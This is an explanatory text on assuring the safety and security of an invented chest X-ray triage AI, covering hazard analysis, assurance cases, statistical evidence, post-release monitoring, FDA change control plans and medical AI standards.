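| Leaked records | Intruder copies old films and reports | Strangers know a patient's diagnosis | Illness, if the patient then avoids the clinic | Hospital deletes films it no longer needs | A doctor may lack the old film that would have prevented a misplaced drain |

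The engineers can often express a control's side effects as a number of patients harmed. Suppose an old viewing program strips the signature from 1% of films, so the tool rejects 1,000 genuine films a year, about 10 of which show a collapsed lung. If staff leave these in the ordinary queue, delay harms about one of the 10 patients, compared with 0.1 if the tool had read the films. Unless staff read the rejected films urgently, signatures are worth having only if they prevent more than about one injury a year. Replacing the old program would prevent these rejections.

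Controls can also interfere with each other. If the quality gate crops a film before the tool checks its signature, the check fails and the tool rejects a genuine film. The number of pairs to compare grows from 45 with ten controls to 780 with 40, so large projects need software to compare them. According to *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), Pereira and colleagues combined a hazard analysis method with a US framework for threats and vulnerabilities to detect conflicts between safety and security constraints automatically.

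### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A list of failures and attacks can miss accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* describes systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding such accidents. It treats accidents as the result of unsafe interactions between parts. Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) divides the method into four steps: defining the purpose of the analysis, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions and identifying loss scenarios.

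For the invented tool, the analysts would start by listing the losses to prevent and deciding which parts of the service they can change. They would then diagram who controls what. The tool controls the order of the queue, the radiologist controls what happens to the patient, and the maker controls which model the hospitals run. Each acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. For instance, the radiologist may not know that the tool is offline.

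The analysts next ask when each action would be unsafe. A flag could be missing when the patient has a collapse, present when the patient has none, too late to matter, or removed too soon. Finally, they look for circumstances that could cause these failures. Suppose the queue software removes a flag as soon as anyone opens the film, because its designers assumed that only radiologists would open films. A junior doctor glances at a flagged film, notices nothing and closes it, and the film drops back to its ordinary place in the queue. The patient then waits longer for a radiologist, even though the tool and the queue software both worked as designed.

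Hazards that arise without a component failing seem to be common when people and machines work closely together. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a mammogram, which staff cannot do because of the radiation. The analysis combined STPA with a method for checking whether each service could fail to happen, happen when nobody needs it, happen early or late, or deliver a wrong value. Many of the hazards identified came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system, rather than from broken components.

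Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems, including a Dutch model in development that warns of sepsis in premature babies. The losses they considered for this model included injury to a baby and loss of patient privacy. They noticed that a model's role can change without a change to its software. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the model in effect controls the doctors, even if its makers call it decision support. They also found that retraining or wider use can outpace the safeguards, a scenario that analysts of systems with fixed abilities do not usually consider.

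This study shows that STPA can be applied to medical AI, but not how thorough the method is. The lead author did the analyses, and for the sepsis model relied mainly on a published article and one preliminary meeting with the developers. Colleagues and experts checked the results, but another analyst working independently might have found different hazards.

STPA-Sec, one of STPA's security extensions, was introduced by William Young and Leveson in 2013. It follows similar steps but concentrates on the vulnerabilities that a system's owners can control, instead of trying to avoid every threat. Analysts using it would ask whether somebody could make the flag disappear on purpose. Anyone with a staff login could do so by opening each flagged film for a second. Removing the flag only when a radiologist files a report would prevent both the accident and the attack.

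However, *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* points out that STPA-Sec does not cover security problems that have no effect on safety, such as breaches of confidentiality, so it might miss the leaked records in the table. Later variants try to fill such gaps. STPA-SafeSec (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) adds security constraints and connects the abstract control diagram to real components. STPA-Priv adds privacy, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020).

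### Separate teams that meet at agreed points

Joint methods require safety and security specialists to work in the same way, but Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, observe that safety engineers value openness and assume that operators mean well, whereas security engineers must assume an intelligent opponent and may treat secrecy as a legitimate control. No joint method had been widely adopted when they wrote. They cite a trial of STPA-Sec on a real automotive system, in which the method was most useful while engineers were still developing the concept and was not sufficient on its own.

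One proposal is for the safety and security teams to work separately but exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. They would also link their records, so that when a security engineer updates the entry for a vulnerability, the related hazards are updated too. If the security team finds a weakness in the update channel, for example, the safety team needs to know at once that its estimate of harm may no longer hold. Waiting for both teams to repeat a full analysis would take too long, since security patches can arrive before they finish.

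Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) developed the proposal further in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*. The safety and security teams first agree on terms, then each does its usual analysis, and finally they work out how conditions in one field can cause conditions in the other. Johnson and colleagues warn against merging the results into a single risk score, because the two fields judge the same design differently. For example, a second cloud server improves safety by keeping the tool running if the first one fails, but it also gives an intruder another way in.

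A synchronisation point works only if each team recognises what the other needs to know. The safety team might regard the disappearing flag as a minor display fault and never mention it. A joint STPA would be more likely to reveal the attack, because both specialists would be looking at the same diagram. But few makers can keep both teams in one room for the whole life of a product, especially since security staff are scarce. A maker would probably do best to run a joint STPA during design, then have the teams work separately with agreed meetings. This judgement is based on practicality rather than measured results, since the framework's benefits were still only projections in 2019.

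### Building the case

An assurance case begins with a top claim. For the invented tool, the claim might be that it is acceptably safe, secure and robust for reordering chest X-rays in these hospitals. The context makes this claim definite by specifying the model version, the quality gate, the intended use and the hospitals' limit of 12 injuries from delay a year. With the gate in place, the tool misses 92 patients, and about 9 of them come to harm. If the hospitals left unflagged films overnight, about 28 would come to harm, which exceeds the limit and would make the claim false.

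The maker then divides the top claim into sub-claims that evidence can support (invented):

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after a miss harms at most 12 patients a year | Sensitivity tests and follow-up of missed patients | Radiologists may take longer to read unflagged films than they did during the follow-up |
| Sensitivity is at least 85% on portable films that pass the gate | Test on 200 confirmed cases | The test films may come from newer scanners than the hospitals use |
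| An intruder cannot change films or the model unnoticed | Signature checks and attempts by hired testers to break in | Someone may have stolen a scanner's key |
| Patients stay safe during an outage | A drill in which doctors check every film | The drill may have taken place on a quiet day |
| Outsiders cannot obtain patients' records | Tests of logins and of what the model reveals | A supplier may keep its own copy of the films |

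A maker can use AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, to produce much of the evidence about the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with part of the written argument.

The first stage, scoping, determines what the model must contribute to the safety of the whole system. The hypothetical tool, for example, might need to move most patients with a collapsed lung to the front of the queue. The maker considers other safeguards, so the model can contribute less if a doctor also glances at every film. The maker must also consider automation bias, since the doctor may become less attentive when relying on the tool.

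In the second stage the maker turns this aim into measurable requirements, which must cover both performance and robustness. Here the maker might require a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 93% on portable films that pass the gate. Experts then check whether a model that met these figures would do what the hospitals need.

In the third stage, the maker specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data set of films must be, and then checks it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for kidney failure. 93.6% of its training data came from men, although hospitals would use it for women too. They also cite a study of retinal images in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled their disagreements over each label instead of taking a majority vote.

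The maker collects separate sets of films for developing the model, for the developers' own tests, and for later verification. The people who collect the verification films look for realistic cases that might make the model fail, and hide them from the developers, who could otherwise correct the model for those films without fixing the general weakness.

In the fourth stage, the developers train and test the model and record their reasons for choices such as the threshold. In the fifth, a sufficiently independent team tests it on the hidden films. This team may also use mathematical proof, but has to explain what the result means in practice. Hawkins and colleagues remark that knowing a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 is little help in predicting how well it works in rain.

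The sixth stage is to put the model into the real system and test it in realistic situations. For the invented tool, this means running it with the hospitals' own queue software. That test could reveal the disappearing flag, which no test of the model alone would find.

AMLAS covers only part of the assurance case. It addresses security only where a security problem affects the safety of the model's output, so the maker needs a separate argument about leaked records. It also assumes that the safety requirements given to the model are correct. It is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before use, so it fits the X-ray tool better than a chatbot.

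AMLAS requires considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

### Why the evidence does not simply add up

Suppose the testers collect 200 portable films that pass the gate and show a confirmed collapse, and the tool flags 180 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 200 patients would give a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 93%, so the result narrowly supports the 85% requirement. If the tool had flagged 178, the lower end would be about 84%, and the maker would need more films.

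A different calculation is useful when a test produces no failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the gate rejects all of 300 severely blurred films, its failure rate on such films is probably below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would have to reject 30,000 such films without a mistake.

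Both calculations require independent trials that resemble real use. If the testers made the 300 films by blurring each of 30 originals in ten ways, the true limit could be closer to 10% than 1%.

Separate results can each look adequate and still fail to support the top claim. Of the 92 patients the tool misses, 80 have department films and 12 have portable ones. Suppose the maker tested 200 confirmed cases of each kind, and the tool found 180 in each test. If sensitivity were 85% for both, at the lower end of the intervals, the tool would miss 120 of the 800 patients with department films and 18 of the 120 with portable films that passed the gate. Delay would then harm about 14 patients a year, more than the 12 the hospitals accept. If the maker had instead tested 2,000 department cases and the tool had found 1,800, the lower end for department films would rise to about 89%, and the same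 calculation would give about 11 patients harmed a year.

More films would not improve the estimate of P2, the chance that a delay leads to harm. If P2 were 14% instead of 10%, the expected 92 misses would harm about 13 patients a year. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in automated driving, where the link between a model's performance scores and the safety of the whole vehicle has not yet been established.

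Results may also share a flaw. If the same radiologists labelled every set of films and tended to overlook thin rims of air, all the tests would overstate sensitivity, and a third test with the same labels would add almost no evidence. Even without a shared flaw, uncertainty accumulates across sub-claims. If five independent sub-claims each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 77%.

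Statistical evidence is weakest against an attacker, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose testers add random noise to 3,000 films that the tool flags, and it still flags every one. The rate at which random noise removes a flag is then probably below 0.1%. This puts no upper limit on how often a calculated change would succeed, because an attacker can repeatedly exploit a weakness that random testing would find only once in a million trials.

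A history without attacks doesn't establish how likely an attack is either. Ten years without one would suggest a rate below about 0.3 attacks a year if attacks came at random and at a constant rate, but Johnson and colleagues warn that an intelligent and motivated adversary can make the real risk substantially higher than engineers estimated.

Security engineers therefore judge a weakness largely by its exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use it. They ask what access, knowledge, equipment and time an attack would need, and whether the attacker could repeat it. Suppose exploiting one weakness in the invented service requires physical access to a scanner and a stolen key, and affects only the films from that scanner. Exploiting another requires only the password to the maker's update server, and affects every hospital that uses the tool. The maker should fix the server weakness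 first, even if nobody has used either one.

Johnson and Kelly suggest using the opportunity for an attack and the access it requires to indicate how likely it is and to guide how much confidence to demand. This is more useful than an invented probability, but it still relies on judgement. If hired testers fail to break into the update server in two weeks, the maker learns only that those testers could not do it in that time with the access they had. A more skilled group might succeed in three days. The assurance case should therefore record the testers' skill, access and time beside the result, just as it records the number of films beside a sensitivity figure.

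### Whether to believe an assurance case

Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British military Nimrod aircraft, for example, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people who wrote it had too readily assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record.

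Bloomfield and Rushby respond to this problem with a method called Assurance 2.0. As Zhao describes it, the case includes defeaters alongside its claims and evidence. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, like the doubts in the last column of the sub-claims table. Bloomfield and Rushby want the people building the case to search for defeaters as they work and record how they resolved each one, so that reviewers can check their reasoning.

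This is a good reply as long as somebody has a reason to look for awkward doubts, since a manufacturer could fill the list with easy ones and answer them all. An outside reviewer would help, though Johnson and Kelly warn that a specialist in safety or security who judges the other field may be overconfident for lack of knowledge. The hypothetical tool would need reviewers from both fields and someone who knows how the hospitals read X-rays.

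Another criticism is that readers can seldom tell from an assurance case how confident to be in its conclusion. Multiplying probabilities gives a figure, such as the 77% above, but the inputs, such as the 95% for each sub-claim, are often guesses. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measure can express confidence. They propose that reviewers ask whether the conclusion follows from the sub-claims, whether the evidence for each is strong enough, and which doubts remain. This avoids the false precision of a score, but it does not give a hospital a simple way to rank two tools. The hospital could at least compare the doubts that remain about each tool and ask which of the possible problems its staff could detect or contain.

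Johnson and Kelly point out that a transparent safety argument can show attackers a system's weaknesses. The maker could publish the claims and main results but show the details of possible attacks only to reviewers who agree to keep them secret. Hospitals would then have to trust those reviewers on any points the hospitals could not check themselves.

The most basic objection to assurance cases is that there is little direct evidence that they reduce harm. Industries that use them usually also have inspectors and accident investigators, so we cannot tell from a good safety record how much the assurance cases contributed. Defenders can reply that writing out an argument exposes gaps, as when the test on 200 department films turned out to be too small to support the limit of 12 injuries. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a tool's documents, then giving some reviewers an assurance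 case and others the same material without one. If the reviewers with the assurance case found more faults, that would be a reason to pay for the extra work, though it would not prove that fewer patients come to harm. Until then, a small maker that cannot do both should probably collect films from another 1,800 confirmed cases rather than write a more elaborate argument.

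## Keeping the requirements met after release

An assurance case describes a tool and the hospitals using it at one moment, and both will change. Suppose the hypothetical hospitals have used the X-ray tool for six months without a quality gate. In that time, radiologists found 500 collapsed lungs, and the tool had flagged 430 of them. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 86%, below the 90% the maker promised.

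Three different events could explain this. One is drift, a distribution shift that develops over time after release. Patients on the wards may have become sicker, for example, so that more of them lie flat for their X-rays. Another is a fault, such as a software update that makes the portable scanners smooth their images and blur thin rims of air. The third is an attack, in which an intruder has replaced the tool's model with a worse one. Retraining the model might correct the drift, but it would do nothing about an intruder.

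### Whether the fall is real

The tool meets about 83 true cases a month. Even if its sensitivity is still 90%, the measured figure will vary from month to month, typically by about one standard error:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 83) ≈ 0.033

The standard error for one month is 3.3 percentage points, so a 4-point fall in a single month is little more than one standard error. That fall means about 12 misses instead of 8, and a tool with nothing wrong would miss 12 or more cases in about one month in eight. Over six months and 500 cases, the standard error shrinks to 1.3 points, so the same fall is about three standard errors and would rarely happen by chance.

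The hospitals should also check whether radiologists are counting cases differently. If they have started to record very thin rims of air that they used to ignore, the 500 cases will include more difficult ones, and the measured sensitivity can fall even though the tool works as well as before. A second radiologist could check for this by rereading the films the tool missed.

### Finding the cause

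The investigators next break the figure down by site and scanner. Suppose the tool missed 40 of 400 collapses on department films but 30 of 100 on portable ones, so the whole fall comes from the portable films. The hospitals could have noticed this much earlier. Portable films show about 17 collapses a month, of which the tool normally misses about two, and five or more misses would happen by chance in only about one month in 45. However, a hospital that checks 20 scanners separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so one bad month on one scanner is a reason to investigate further but not to replace the scanner.

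The investigators then list what changed and when, using the version numbers of the tool and scanners, the threshold, and the login and update records. They should copy these records before anyone reinstalls software, because reinstalling may erase evidence of an intruder along with the fault. A fall in performance that starts on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it, though an intruder could choose the same day to hide an attack.

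A stored reference set helps investigators tell whether the tool or the films have changed. On the day of release, the maker runs the tool on 200 films and keeps the films and scores where nobody can alter them. The invented tool always gives the same film the same score, so the investigators can repeat the test at any time. If any score differs, something in the software or its settings has changed. If all 200 match, the investigators should compare recent films with older ones from the same scanners, looking at sharpness, brightness and the patient's position.

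Finally, they test file integrity by checking the hash of the model file and the signatures on the films. A mismatch shows that a file has changed, but the cause could be a failing disk rather than tampering. The check also cannot detect tampering that happened before the maker or the scanner signed the file.

In this example, all 200 scores match, the hashes and signatures are valid, and one manufacturer's portable films have been smoother since a scanner update. The investigators can test whether the update caused the change by undoing it on one scanner and comparing that scanner's films with those from the others.

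### Whether to keep using the tool

The hospitals have to decide what to do with the tool before they know the cause. At the usual rate of harm, one in ten patients whose film waits, the choices compare as follows (invented figures):

| Choice | Patients with a collapse who wait, per month | Patients harmed, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the tool | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| Send all portable films to urgent human reading | 6.7 | 0.7 |
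| Stop the tool and use the ordinary queue | 83 | 8.3 |
| Stop the tool and have a doctor glance at every film | 12.5 | 1.3 |

Stopping the tool without a replacement would harm about seven more patients a month than leaving it running, even though its performance has worsened. Restricting it to department films is the safest choice here but requires about 55 urgent readings a day.

Evidence of an attack would change the decision. The 86% figure describes the past six months, and an intruder who controls the model could make it perform much worse tomorrow. The hospitals should stop using the tool and have a doctor look at every film. If enough doctors are available, this would harm barely more patients than the degraded tool does.

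The maker could also return to an earlier version, and the FDA asks makers in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) whether they have criteria for this. Going back would not help here because the tool has not changed, and an older version may bring back a security flaw that the maker has since fixed.

### Watching outcomes and watching inputs

Outcome monitoring compares the tool's answers with the diagnoses doctors eventually reach. It measures what matters to patients, but it is slow when cases are rare or the diagnosis comes late. Researchers in the Swedish breast screening trial had to wait up to two years to count interval cancers.

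It also misses errors that the tool and the doctors share. If the smoothing hid the 20 extra collapses from the radiologists too, the hospitals would record only 480 cases, of which the tool flagged 430. Measured sensitivity would be almost 90%, and nobody would notice a problem. The FDA asks makers whether errors in their reference diagnoses are likely to coincide with the device's errors, and how they will track misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events. Most of the invented tool's misses would probably be in this group, since nine in ten cause no harm.

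Monitoring by inputs compares new films with the reference films. It needs no diagnoses, so it can use every film. Suppose 10% of portable films normally fall below a certain sharpness, and 20% do after the scanner update. The hospitals take about 385 portable films a week, so the number below that sharpness would rise from about 38 to 77, an increase of more than six standard errors. Only about four portable films show a collapse in the same week.

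However, a change in the films does not mean that any patient is worse off, because the tool might read the smoother films just as well. With over 8,000 films a month, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. A rise in the share of portable films from 20% to 21.5% would be more than three standard errors, but might mean only that the wards were busy.

Input checks also miss any failure that leaves the films unchanged, such as a wrong threshold or a replaced model, so the hospitals need both methods. When an input check flags a scanner, staff can review the confirmed cases from that scanner without waiting for the next routine count.

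Hospitals and makers disagree about who should do this work. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). MedTech Dive reported that hospitals and medical groups replied that makers should be responsible for monitoring, and that many hospitals lack the resources for it.

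Hospitals have a good case for leaving the overall figures to the maker. A maker that pooled results from ten groups like the invented one would collect 500 cases in about 18 days instead of six months. But if only one group had the smoothing scanners, a 4-point fall in its sensitivity would lower the pooled figure by only 0.4 points. The maker also cannot see when a hospital updates its scanners. Hospitals therefore can't hand over the whole task, though they could reasonably ask makers to supply the software and the reference films.

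### Security patches and revalidation

Makers also change their tools on purpose. Suppose somebody discovers that a specially made image file can give an attacker control of the invented tool's server. The maker writes a patch the same day, but the repaired component rounds brightness values slightly differently. This shifts every score a little, so films near the threshold may gain or lose a flag. The patch needs testing for safety before it is installed, but the server remains open to attack in the meantime.

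The maker can do the most useful test within hours by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 confirmed cases. If every score is identical, the patch is very unlikely to have changed any diagnosis. If four films lose their flag and two gain one, sensitivity has fallen by 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.24. Testing each version on a different set of 1,000 cases would give a standard error of 1.3 points, far too large to detect such a small change.

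A fuller test with the hospitals' own scanners and queue software might take a week. Whether to wait depends on how likely an attack is during that week. Suppose an unexpected fault in the patch has a 1 in 20 chance of cutting sensitivity to 80% for a month before anyone notices. That would harm about 0.8 more patients than usual, so installing the patch without the fuller test carries an expected harm of about 0.04 patients. An attack that disabled the tool for ten days would harm about 2.5 more patients. If the chance of such an attack during the week is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm from waiting is 0.0025 patients, and the maker should finish the test. If criminals are already using the flaw and the chance is 1 in 10, the expected harm is 0.25 patients, and the hospitals should install the patch immediately.

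The hospitals can sometimes avoid this choice by making the flaw harder to reach. If they stopped loading discs of scans from outside clinics into the tool for a week, an attacker would first have to get into the hospital network.

### Changes approved in advance

A maker that wants to retrain its model on the smoother films faces a further delay, because in the United States it generally needs new permission from the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how it will test them, for the FDA to review together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

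The FDA issued the current final guidance on these plans in August 2025. Like the 2024 edition, it recommends a plan with three parts.

The description of modifications lists each planned change. For the invented tool, one entry might be retraining on films from new portable scanners to keep bedside sensitivity at 85% or more. According to the FDA's 2024 edition, the list should be short and specific. It should also state how often updates will come, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

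The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker sets the pass mark beforehand and keeps the test films away from the developers. If the new version fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change. The maker may test again only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

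The maker also has to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the protocol allowed each update to lose one percentage point of sensitivity from the previous version. After five updates, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 85%, and delay would harm 15 patients a year instead of 10, although every update had passed. A comparison with the original would reveal the loss.

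The protocol also covers security. The FDA asks how the maker will stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting training data, which matters because every retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. The National Law Review notes that under the 2025 guidance, a maker may also need to describe how it manages cybersecurity risks when it releases updates.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, retraining on smooth films might raise sensitivity at the bedside but lower it slightly in the department. A later change to the threshold could then affect the two groups differently.

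One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the invented tool. The software moves chest X-rays up the radiologist's queue if a feeding tube seems misplaced. Its plan allows the maker to raise sensitivity by retraining and to add more types of X-ray machine. The maker then uses the same images to train the software to find collapsed lungs, which it does with the same sensitivity and specificity. The maker still has to submit a new application because the plan did not include this use.

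A maker that departs from its own protocol will probably also need to submit a new application. In another example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one it had described, which the FDA treats as a change outside the plan. The FDA would also expect a new application for a version that patients use themselves, or for one meant for patients outside the intended use.

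The plan permits changes but does not require them. The FDA does not count it as a deviation if a maker never makes a planned change, so a hospital whose tool is drifting cannot rely on the plan to get it retrained. A plan also cannot include a repair for a fault that nobody foresaw. If such a repair could significantly affect the tool's performance, the maker will probably have to apply to the FDA again, and hospitals have to restrict the tool or stop using it in the meantime.

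### When the underlying model changes

All this assumes that the maker decides when its model changes, but makers of generative tools, which produce text or images, often build on a general-purpose model that another company runs and updates.

Suppose a company's software sends radiologists' reports to such a model and searches its replies for the words "collapsed lung". The model's developer then releases a new version that writes "pneumothorax" instead. The software stops raising alerts, even though the new version may interpret the reports more accurately. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) mentions output formatting and what the model refuses to answer among the features that an underlying model may influence.

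In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for changes to these devices that range from having the maker only document a change in its own quality records to requiring the FDA's permission first. A predetermined change control plan is one possibility in between.

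Such a plan works poorly in this case unless the maker knows in advance what changes are coming. The maker can promise to test every new version of the underlying model before use only if it can keep the old version running in the meantime. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA holds that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, and asks how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to updates.

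The most useful contract term would probably be a fixed version of the model, with several months' notice before the developer withdraws it. Without a fixed version, the software maker could run 200 stored reports through the model every day. If the software normally gets 90% right, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test would detect a fall to 80% by the next morning but not a fall to 88%. A fixed version may miss improvements that make the model more resistant to prompt injection, so the maker would have to decide whether to update, as with a security patch.

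The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer gives the agency confidential information that device makers can refer to in their applications. This would help reviewers understand the model, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety themselves (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Because the file is voluntary, a developer with little interest in medicine could decline to submit one.

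Comments close on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that people and organisations had already submitted more than 500, with widely varying advice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but said "that's not always happening". Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices change. There is no experience yet to settle the matter, because the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI devices but none that uses generative AI.

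The paper also raises the question of whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter list repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of samples, and checks for drift among the possible monitoring methods. This trade-off is reasonable where monitoring would reveal a problem quickly. For a disease one-tenth as common as collapsed lung, however, the invented hospitals would need five years to collect 500 cases, the number that revealed a fall of 4 points. A device for such a disease needs strong evidence before release, unless its maker can pool cases from many hospitals.

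## What technical standards ask for

The maker of the invented X-ray tool can follow instructions published by standards bodies for much of the work of analysing hazards, modelling threats and testing for blur. A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree on requirements, methods or terms for a kind of product or activity. Most standards relevant to diagnostic AI come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American body. Their committees include experts from companies, regulators, universities and hospitals.

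Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it can count as evidence of legal compliance. In the EU, the Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The law then presumes that a maker who follows this "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirements it covers, though an authority can still show that the product falls short. The presumption is limited to what the standard covers, according to the Commission's request for standards under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A standard on record keeping therefore gives no presumption about robustness.

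In the United States, the FDA keeps a database of recognised standards, and a manufacturer can declare in its application that its device conforms to one of them. This can reduce the evidence the manufacturer has to submit on what the standard covers, but the FDA still judges the device.

Some documents from standards bodies, such as technical reports, provide information but set no requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that a document offering only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity.

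### What each document makes a maker do

For safety, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, list hazards, estimate the risk from each, reduce it, and keep monitoring it after the device goes on sale. The manufacturer must consider ways of reducing risk in a fixed order: a safer design, then protective measures, and only then warnings and training. If the hypothetical tool misses too many collapsed lungs on bedside films, its manufacturer cannot just rely on a warning in the manual when a better model or a quality gate is practicable.

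AAMI 34971 applies this process to machine learning without adding steps. It describes hazards that makers who are used to ordinary software might overlook, such as biased training data, users who trust the output too much, and systems that keep learning after release. ISO has been drafting a successor, TS 24971-2.

IEC 81001-5-1 covers security throughout the life of health software. The maker has to set security requirements, model threats, write and test the code accordingly, track components from other suppliers, and deal with weaknesses that outsiders report. ANSI/AAMI SW96 covers how the maker estimates, reduces and reviews security risks.

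Neither was written mainly for machine learning, and AAMI CR515 fills part of that gap. Hogan Lovells count 15 types of threat in it, including "output integrity" attacks, which manipulate the model's predictions while it is in use. AAMI issued it as a consensus report, a short form of guidance, because the threats were developing too fast for a full standard. AAMI (2026) states that the FDA had added the report to its database by March 2026. Hogan Lovells also report that the FDA now asks detailed security questions even about products that have only a USB port and never connect to the internet.

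The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys three kinds of evidence: statistical tests, such as sensitivity on 1,000 blurred films; formal methods, which prove a property mathematically; and empirical methods, such as trials where the system is used. Part 2 explains how to use formal methods. The maker states the property to prove, for example that a brightness change of less than 1% never removes the flag, and the range of inputs for which it should hold.

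Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system carrying out a protective function correctly, such as stopping a radiotherapy beam when the patient moves. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI in this field by whether engineers can assure the technology with existing methods, with additional ones, or not at all. It also classifies them by how closely the AI is involved, from making decisions within the protective function to helping engineers design it. Because it is a technical report, it imposes no requirements. The TS 22440 series is meant to go further, but it was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from the Luxembourg government.

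| Document | Requirement | What the maker does | Edition and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Safety | Sets limits for risk, then analyses, reduces and monitors it | Standard, third edition, 2019 |
| AAMI 34971 | Safety | Looks for hazards specific to machine learning | Guidance, 2023 |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Safety | The same, as part of ISO's own guidance | Draft in 2025 |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | Security | Builds security into development and maintenance | Standard, 2021 |
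| ANSI/AAMI SW96 | Security | Estimates, reduces and reviews security risks | Standard, 2023 |
| AAMI CR515 | Security | Adds threats to the model and its data | Consensus report, 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness | Chooses and applies tests or proofs for neural networks | Part 1, technical report, 2021; Part 2, standard, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety | Classifies the AI and its role in a protective function | Technical report, 2024 |
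| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Functional safety | Not settled | In development, July 2026 |

### How a security risk reaches the safety file

SW96 sets up a security process that runs alongside the ISO 14971 safety process. When the security team finds a risk that could injure a patient, it reports the risk to the safety team.

Suppose the security team finds that an intruder on the hospital network could stop the invented tool's flags from reaching the radiologists' screens. The team records the target, the weakness and how easy the attack would be. Because patients could be hurt, the weakness also goes into the safety file as a new cause of a hazardous situation already listed there, in which a patient with a collapsed lung waits without a flag. The safety team already has an estimate that this delay harms one patient in ten. If staff took a day to notice the missing flags, about 2.5 more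 patients would wait and 0.25 would be harmed.

Each team also has to review the controls that the other proposes. If the safety team proposed an alarm for any day without flags, the security team would check that the same intruder could not switch it off.

The safety team cannot get the probability of an attack from the security team's exploitability rating. A cautious manufacturer can avoid inventing a probability by assuming the attack happens and asking whether the resulting harm would be acceptable.

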